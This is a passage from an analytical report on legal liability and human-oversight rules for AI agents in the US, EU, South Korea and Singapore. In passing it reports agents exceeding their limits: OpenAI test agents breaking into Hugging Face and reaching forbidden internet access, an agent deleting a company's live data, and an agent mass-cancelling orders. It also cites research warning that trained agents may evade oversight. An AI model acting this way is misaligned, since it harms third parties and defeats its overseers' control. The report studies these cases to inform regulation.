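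The customers might sue the model company as well. The company could not blame the model's autonomy either, but it could point out that the retailer had given the agent unlimited power to cancel. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, expects AI suppliers to make human review a condition of use in their contracts. Such a term would not bind the retailer's customers, but it would help the model company argue that the retailer had ignored a precaution it had agreed to take. If a jury put 70 per cent of the fault on the retailer and 30 per cent on the model company, their shares of the $200,000 would be $140,000 and $60,000.

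Foreseeability is likely to be the most difficult issue. The model company might argue that nobody could have predicted mass cancellations from a model that had handled millions of orders correctly. That argument is permitted, but it is close to the forbidden one that the AI acted autonomously, and Californian courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. Each published incident weakens the foreseeability argument, because it becomes harder for developers to deny that they knew agents sometimes do such things.

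### Authority to act for somebody else

Congress addressed the lack of human review, at least for contracts, before today's AI agents existed. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" to include a program acting "without review or action by an individual at the time of the action". A contract is not invalid just because such a program made it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the courts to decide when that condition is met.

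US courts would probably look to the law of agency, which covers one person acting for another. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains its main categories, which apply quite well to a personal AI agent that books a hotel for the wrong weekend. Suppose a shopper told the agent to book the first weekend in May and it booked the second. It had no actual authority to do that. It might still have had apparent authority, if something the shopper did led the hotel reasonably to believe that the shopper had authorised the booking. Connecting the agent to a payment account might or might not be enough. If the shopper noticed the mistake and went on the trip anyway, that would be ratification, which makes an unauthorised act binding afterwards. The firm says nobody has settled answers yet for shopping agents.

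Scholars disagree about how far existing legal categories can apply to AI agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises several of their articles. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes, and he criticises the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego is less confident about agency law. She calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent after someone else starts using it. For example, a developer could set up a shopping agent to prefer shops that share revenue with the developer, and the shopper might never know. Agency law has well-developed rules on the duties between a person who gives instructions and the one who carries them out, but it doesn't obviously cover a third party with this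 kind of influence.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, agency law allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against a software supplier. Derek Mobley alleges that screening software Workday supplies to employers discriminated against him on grounds of race, age and disability. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had delegated to it part of the work of choosing and rejecting applicants.

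The agent in that theory is Workday, a company that can break the law and pay damages, so the court did not have to decide whether software can commit a wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the case suggests an AI supplier can be directly liable alongside the business that uses its product. But the court decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that the software discriminated. The theory also relies on statutes that expressly include agents, and a customer with a cancelled order has no equivalent statute to use against the model company.

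Colorado gave people more rights over automated decisions when it passed SB 26-189 in 2026. A person who receives an adverse decision from an automated system on something important, such as a job or a loan, can obtain an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision. The review happens afterwards, so a business does not need someone to approve every rejection in advance. Later review works better for a rejected job application, which an employer can reconsider, than for a deleted database. SB 26-189 is a new law aimed at automated decisions, so it fits only loosely with the view that existing law is enough.

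### Hacking law and intent

The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with the help of AI, including those who send agents to access data illegally, according to Baker McKenzie. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove, which is a serious problem when nobody wanted the agent to break in.

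The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff set up the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but they did not tell the agents to attack another company and did not know it was happening at the time. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) believes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, but finds the question more complex when an agent does it.

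Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident would make it "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

Substituting an employee for the AI agent makes a bigger legal difference than Ohm's sentence suggests. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company if the employee was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. The imagined employee therefore supplies the intent prosecutors need. Without one, they would have to find that intent in somebody at OpenAI. Roll Call reports that Ohm acknowledged this limit on existing law, telling the senators that hacking laws could fall short in some cases because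 legislators wrote the intent requirement for human offenders.

Some lawyers think prosecutors could overcome this problem. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. Kajunju argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, the conduct is at least "knowing". This argument has some force, particularly because an OpenAI team had seen agents get forbidden internet access in late May. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from intending a particular agent to enter a particular computer. Kajunju's argument fits negligence better, because a negligence claim may only require that a careful company would have foreseen the danger.

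In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, likened an AI developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner does not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could. Most people would agree that the owner should pay, but that does not make the owner guilty of a crime that requires intent.

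Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also doubted that amending the law would necessarily help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

A famous early case appears to contradict him, but the defendant's intent differed from OpenAI's. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he had planned and disabled parts of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that some people see no difference between his case and those of the AI companies. The appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, though not the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas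 OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a test environment.

### Who "accessed" Amazon

A private company can also sue under the CFAA if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. A firm that has had to rebuild machines and hire outside specialists could easily show that loss, but it would still have to prove that the access was intentional and that the defendant was the one who accessed the computer. That last point was the main issue in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company.

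Perplexity's web browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon objected and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on the assistant's technical design. The assistant took screenshots on the user's own computer and sent them to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

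In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Ferguson makes the same comparison, but here it favours the developer, because the shopper was the one using the tool. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon may sue users if they are the ones accessing the site, and quotes the court's footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. He also thinks that a software company that does more to help its users may cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible itself.

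The ruling gives OpenAI less protection than Perplexity because OpenAI was running the agents itself, not on behalf of a shopper. Cooley notes that a company with more control over its agent, or whose servers communicate directly with the other party's, might still be the one accessing the computer. So a claimant against OpenAI might prove access but still fail to prove intent. The court was also considering only a preliminary injunction under two hacking statutes, and it left tort and contract claims open.

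A California court may soon have to consider some of this. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages, so winning would not compensate anyone for their losses. The Ninth Circuit's decision in the Amazon case may help the group, because it read the law as covering someone who causes access as well as someone who gains it. OpenAI called the breach serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

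Ohm told the senators that victims could already use state negligence and product liability law, along with the bans on unfair and deceptive practices, without waiting for a new hacking law. He praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations. But he told Liu to expect "a lot of confusing case law" and said he would prefer a clearer statute, with strict liability for the gravest harms. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was already planning a bill on developers' and users' liability.

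Congress was still divided on December 2, when Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies in response to hacking by agents, while Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws. That complaint is awkward for the administration, which has been telling the public that those laws are enough.

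## The case for requiring human oversight: the European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea have passed laws that require businesses to arrange human supervision of certain AI systems in advance. British and American authorities mostly step in after a customer has lost money or a company has misled somebody. A regulator enforcing an oversight duty can act while the AI system still appears to be working.

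The best argument for requiring human oversight is that money can't repair every harm. Although £50 makes up for a cancelled kettle order, no payment really makes up for a night in a cell after a camera system mistakes someone for a wanted man. Courts award damages in such cases because they have nothing better to offer. For harms like these, prevention is better than compensation, even if it costs businesses more.

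Many victims also never learn that they have a claim. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the EU's main AI law, argues that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Commission considers existing law insufficient for this problem. A customer whose order disappears will notice within days, but a job applicant whom an agent rejected for a bad reason gets the same email as other rejected applicants. If few victims complain, the threat of lawsuits gives an employer little reason to be careful.

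Some supporters go further and argue that people are owed a human decision on important matters, even if a machine would decide just as accurately. An official can listen to an explanation, make an exception and answer for the result. The argument is weaker for minor decisions such as refunds, which few people would insist on having a human make. And if people decide less accurately than the machine, requiring a human decision will mean that some applicants are wrongly refused a job or a loan.

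Regulators can also fine a company for neglecting an oversight duty even if no one has suffered a loss. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under contract, data protection or liability law.

A few human oversight rules require a person to make each decision, but most require only that a person be able to intervene, which costs much less and prevents less harm.

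### Rules that require a human decision each time

The AI Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their involvement, such as by comparing faces on a station camera with a list of suspects. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. They may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. The Act's preamble, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

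The cameras can still scan 100,000 faces without anyone watching, because the rule applies only to what happens after the system matches a face. An agent that recognised a banned football fan at a stadium gate and cancelled his ticket on its own would break the rule.

The word "separately" matters because two checks catch more errors when the checkers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match only once in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second checker sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays near one in ten. Even two conscientious checkers may both fail on faces that look alike, so the true figure is probably in between.

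EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the protection. A weaker safeguard in Article 26(10) still applies when police search recorded footage for a suspect. They may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

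Payment law has a more familiar form of per-action review. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, and the British rules derived from it, a bank must generally authenticate a customer who makes an electronic payment, using at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee. An agent with approval to pay one hotel £400 cannot use that approval to pay £450 or to pay a different hotel.

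This check would not have helped the shopper whose agent booked the wrong weekend. The rule requires the approval screen to show the amount and the payee, which were both correct, but not the dates. Lawmakers designed authentication to stop thieves, and it is much better at establishing that a customer approved a payment than that they understood the purchase.

Banks may also skip the check in some cases, such as online payments of up to €30 (within a running limit) and payments to payees on the customer's trusted list. Each exemption lets a personal agent make some payments without asking the customer. A customer could also let the agent read both the stored password and the text message with the security code. The agent could then make further payments, which the bank would receive as properly authenticated even though no person had approved them.

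### Limits on automated decisions

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited decisions that machines make about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This usually covers refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, but usually not choosing which advertisement to show.

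The right has three exceptions. A business may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A business that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So Article 22 often requires human review after an automated decision, much like Colorado's new law, instead of requiring a human to make the decision.

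A business cannot avoid Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning should cover an AI recruitment agent whose rankings a manager simply accepts.

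Britain inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Businesses can now make most significant automated decisions without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a manager's approval does not count as human involvement if the manager approves every result unread.

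An agent can therefore refuse loans in Britain without a person making each decision, provided that a person is available afterwards. The EU may move in the same direction. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but legislators were still negotiating them in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Rules that require the power to intervene

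The main oversight rules in the AI Act are in Article 14, for developers, and Article 26, for deployers. Both apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. An employer might receive 2,000 applications and use an agent to read the CVs, rank the applicants, invite the best to interviews and reject the rest by email.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reflects the July 2026 amendments, Article 14(1) requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A record that somebody reads a month later would not meet this requirement.

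Under Article 14(2), the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The article does not list purely financial loss, although a financial decision can affect fundamental rights, for example through discrimination.

Under Article 14(3), oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. An agent that sends rejections by itself should therefore have stronger oversight than a program that only suggests a ranking, though the Act doesn't specify how much stronger. The developer can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the employer to put in place, or do both.

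Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a)** Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter should be able to notice that the agent has rejected every applicant over 50.
- **(b)** Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- **(c)** Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean a strong candidate, or only a CV that resembles those of current staff.
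- **(d)** Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **(e)** Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of these clauses requires anyone to approve each rejection. The agent could send hundreds of emails before a recruiter looked at one, as long as the recruiter could monitor and stop the agent. Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to monitor the system, stop it, and reverse its results where possible.

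The last two powers don't fit agents very well. A person can override a recommendation because some time passes before anyone acts on it. An agent's output may be the action itself, as in the PocketOS deletion, which leaves no time to override or stop it. Stopping an agent midway can also cause problems, such as a payroll run that pays some staff twice and others not at all, so the "safe state" needs planning in advance.

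A stricter reading of Article 14 would require the developer of an agent that can do irreversible harm within seconds to build in an approval step or a preset limit, as Article 14(3) allows. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and a stop button alone does not make it effective when harm can happen that quickly. This reading seems right for the most dangerous actions, but no court has ruled on it.

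Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may produce agents that evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Such drift would be a problem under Article 14(4)(a), because a recruiter who learned the agent's weaknesses in January may be watching for the wrong ones by June.

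### What the deployer must do

Most of the employer's duties are organisational. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them in twelve paragraphs, starting with a duty to use the system according to the developer's instructions.

Article 26(2), the central provision on oversight, requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority may be the hardest for a company to give. A junior recruiter who needs to find a director before pausing the agent doesn't really have it. Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own resources, so there is no minimum number of supervisors and no limit on how many agents one person may watch.

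The employer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative (26(4)). Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that even proper use presents a risk, it must tell the developer and the regulator and suspend the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

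Employers must also warn workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (26(7)), and deployers must tell applicants when such a system is helping to make decisions about them (26(11)). Public authorities may not use an unregistered system (26(8)). Deployers must use the developer's information in any data protection assessment the law requires of them (26(9)), and cooperate with regulators (26(12)). The biometric rules are in Article 26(10).

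Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system, not merely someone who is present, and that a regulator can hardly verify this ability. An inspector can confirm that the employer appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would notice a bad rejection, which depends on how well people catch errors at all. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks a developer can prove the ability only by promising to pay if oversight fails.

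That objection is serious but probably goes too far. An inspector could slip known errors into the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter catches, much as airports test their baggage screeners. The Act doesn't expressly require such tests. Without them, an employer might satisfy an inspector by showing an organisation chart and some training certificates.

### Which agents are high-risk

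The AI Act does not define an AI agent. As Nannini and colleagues point out, the Act still covers agents because they meet every part of its definition of an AI system, but Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to most of them. Those articles apply to AI systems that are certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. They also apply to specified uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

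The table uses examples from Nannini and colleagues, together with the uses on the Annex III list.

| Agent | Usually high-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent that ranks applicants | Yes | Little, because ranking applicants normally involves profiling them |
| Customer-service agent that gives refunds and changes orders | No | Using it for decisions on credit, or on life or health insurance |
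| Accounting agent that checks and pays invoices | No | Using it to assess a person's creditworthiness |
| Coding agent that writes and releases software | No | Making it a safety component of critical infrastructure |

The two incidents from 2026 would not have triggered these duties, even if the duties had been in force. PocketOS was using an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI was testing its models, and the Act largely exempts testing before release, although it has separate rules for developers of the most powerful models.

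The weakest part of the European position is how the Act selects systems. It selects them by the kind of decision they make, which is sensible if the main worry is an unfair rejection or a wrongful arrest, but it takes no account of how fast an agent acts or how much it can delete. The Commission reviews its list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones, but only within the eight existing areas, so covering an ordinary shop's order desk would take new legislation.

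### The draft guidelines

In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these categories in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a person and declaring the system safe, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the Annex III list. If it did, a company could avoid the duty to provide effective oversight by providing token oversight.

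A developer can still exempt a listed system that does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The person's role may help show that the task is minor. For example, software that sorts university applications by level of study can qualify. Software that also scores the applications probably does not qualify, and a system that profiles people never qualifies.

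The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The employer might use one agent to turn CVs into plain text, another to score them and a third to send the rejections. The first agent might be exempt by itself, but not as part of this chain. If each agent were judged separately, developers could split a high-risk system into small pieces that each looked harmless.

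General-purpose agents may count as high-risk more often than their developers expect. According to the general part of the draft, a system will count as high-risk if the European Commission finds that it is advertised for a broad range of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of service excluding recruitment will not be enough if the advertising shows the agent choosing job candidates. An employer that turns a general assistant into a recruitment agent may also take on the developer's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose.

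These guidelines were still not final as of early December. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The postponed dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU made both changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

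Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, which is valuable when the legal test is as vague as "effectively overseen". The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its research service. The standard on human oversight was still in development.

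The postponement weakens the claim that an oversight duty protects people before harm occurs. Agents are already screening job applicants, and for another year Article 22 of the GDPR will be the main EU rule guaranteeing those applicants a human decision or review. The AI Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long for them.

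### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's oversight duty is already in force under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in particular areas. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. The Act also lists the assessment of school pupils and lets the government add other areas by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

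Article 34 of the Korean Act requires businesses to ensure "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, as translated in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). They must also plan for risks, explain the system's results, protect users and keep records of what they have done. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the supervision duty as requiring a mechanism for people to intervene. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the duty doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

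The accompanying rules are more practical than the EU's text in some respects. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a business must define when and how people can intervene, and provide ways to interrupt the system and roll back what it has done. It must also train its staff and name a responsible manager. The rollback requirement would be especially useful with agents because it gives a business good reason to keep backups where the agent can't reach them, which PocketOS's hosting arrangement failed to do. But rollback can't unsend an email or recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

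The Korean duty falls on companies that develop AI or provide products and services that use it. It may not cover an employer that buys an AI recruitment agent for its own use, whereas Article 26 of the EU's Act clearly would. Korea's penalties are also much smaller, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so for now a large company has more reason to worry about its reputation.

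### The cancelled orders under European law

If the retailer were in the EU, it would probably have no high-risk duties for its customer-service agent, even after December 2027, because cancelling kettle orders is not on the Annex III list. The retailer could let the agent run unsupervised overnight without breaching Article 26, though customers would still have to be told they were dealing with AI. The Korean duty probably wouldn't apply either.

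The answer could change in two ways. If the agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it might be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. The answer could also change if the retailer had bought a general-purpose agent that its developer advertised for every kind of office work, including hiring. Under the draft guidelines, that agent could be high-risk as a whole. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the retailer would owe the oversight duties even though it used the agent only for orders.

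If it did, the retailer would need a competent person with the authority to stop the agent, and would have to monitor the agent according to the developer's instructions. Even if those instructions required a night supervisor, the retailer could comply fully and still let down hundreds of customers before the supervisor stopped the agent.

The GDPR might matter more. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, and the agent cancelled 4,000 contracts without human involvement. The retailer would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22. It could argue that automated order handling was necessary for its contracts, but a regulator might reply that a shop can sell kettles while a person approves the cancellations. If the regulator was right, the retailer should have had a person decide each cancellation.

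That would be a surprisingly strict result for such small losses, and a regulator might prefer to reserve Article 22 for more serious decisions. If the retailer could rely on the contract exception, its customers could demand that a person review their cancellations, but most would have bought a kettle elsewhere before the review took place.

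## The case for limits set in advance: Singapore, security agencies and trading rules

Singapore's government and the cyber security agencies of several countries want people to put most of their effort into setting an agent's permissions and limits before it starts, and to save their approvals for a few serious actions. For example, a retailer that had to approve every order its agent cancelled would need staff on duty all night. It could instead spend an afternoon deciding how many orders the agent may cancel before it has to stop.

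The practical argument for preset limits is that a limit built into the order system works as fast as the agent does, at any hour. The person who sets it can also review a month of ordinary cancellations first, whereas someone approving cancellations at night sees only one order at a time.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues make a philosophical case for the same approach in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Their example is a personal agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She gains little from the agent if she approves every reply, but if she only looks for patterns afterwards, she may find out too late that it sent unpublished results to a journalist. They propose that she write down in advance the rules and values the agent should follow and when it should ask her, then read its logs and revise what she wrote.

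A human secretary learns much of this from colleagues and can ask when something is unclear. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no such background, so the leader has to make her expectations explicit. This requirement is the main weakness of the approach, because nobody can write down everything a good secretary knows. They accept that she will still have to step in sometimes, under conditions she has set in advance. They also think she must answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral duty to answer rather than a legal duty to pay, but like strict liability, it does not depend on fault.

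### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the ministry's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and published a revised version in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

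IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent is able to do from how freely it decides what to do. The retailer can limit the agent's abilities by letting it read orders but not cancel them. It can limit the agent's freedom by making it follow a fixed procedure, such as cancelling only when the customer has asked and the goods are still in the warehouse. PocketOS had a problem with its coding agent's abilities, since the agent could reach credentials for the live system.

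IMDA prefers to have software enforce limits rather than rely on the agent to follow instructions. A retailer could tell its agent never to cancel an order worth more than £300, but a language model may misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. If the order system refuses such cancellations, the limit holds even when the model makes these mistakes.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any that break them. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5 per cent, the agent could not send more than $525,000. But the agent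 could still approve a false expense claim that met the rules.

Dayos, a business automation company, sorts its agent's IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The company saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study has no figures on errors, so it is better evidence that the arrangement is practical than that it is safe.

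Dayos puts password resets in the lowest-risk group, which is debatable. Criminals have broken into large companies by persuading help desks to reset a password. Staff can easily undo the reset, but they may not be able to undo what an intruder did after getting in.

### Named people and chosen checkpoints

IMDA expects organisations to divide responsibility for an agent among named groups. Senior managers decide what the agent may be used for and which data it may access. Product teams test and monitor it, security teams set its basic protections, and the employees who use it report faults. At the retailer, the head of operations might set the cancellation limit and a duty manager might have the power to restart the agent after a pause.

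Each agent should also have its own identity in the company's systems, so that the log shows which agent did what. IMDA recommends linking that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The last option seems weak unless the supervising agent is linked to a person, because an investigator needs someone who can explain why the agent had so much access. A more useful rule is that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have.

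The framework then asks organisations to choose the points at which an agent must stop for approval. IMDA suggests four kinds:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
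- **Actions the user has chosen**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A retailer could not apply this list literally. Its agent sends messages all day, and it would save little work if a person had to approve each one. The retailer has to decide which messages need approval, perhaps those that promise compensation or tell a customer that an order is cancelled. IMDA mostly leaves that judgement to the business.

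The framework is clearer about what the system should do when a supervisor can't be reached. IMDA recommends that it refuse, by default, any action that needs approval. At the retailer, a large batch of cancellations would therefore wait until morning. IMDA also advises businesses to check how often approvers reject actions and how long they take to decide, to test for automation bias.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A retailer that set no limits on its agents would not be fined for ignoring the framework, but a customer suing it for negligence might use the framework as evidence of what a careful business would have done. That argument will get stronger if most businesses adopt the framework.

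### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May. It is mainly about research priorities, but a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. In the principle on human oversight, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

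"Impossible" is too strong a word for reviewing every action at a small shop that cancels ten orders a day. It becomes more accurate as the number of actions rises, and how many are too many depends on how long each review takes. Some contributors work for companies that sell agents and would lose business under a strict approval rule. But academics and government safety institutes also contributed, and the point about volume is hard to dispute.

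Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for common mistakes, which soon show up in the record, but is riskier for rare ones. If an agent had a one per cent chance of going badly wrong each night, it would get through 300 nights without trouble about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So almost a year without trouble only just rules out an average of three or four bad nights a year. The retailer could reasonably stop approving individual cancellations after such a record, but it should keep the limit on how many the agent can make.

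A separate principle is that people should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and reverse its actions, using controls that the agent can't change. The report describes several designs from industry. IBM's works in steps, from slowing the agent down to isolating sensitive systems and finally shutting the agent off for good. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that staff can undo a whole group at once. The retailer could use this to restore all the orders cancelled since midnight, unless it had already sold the goods to somebody else.

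### Advice from security agencies

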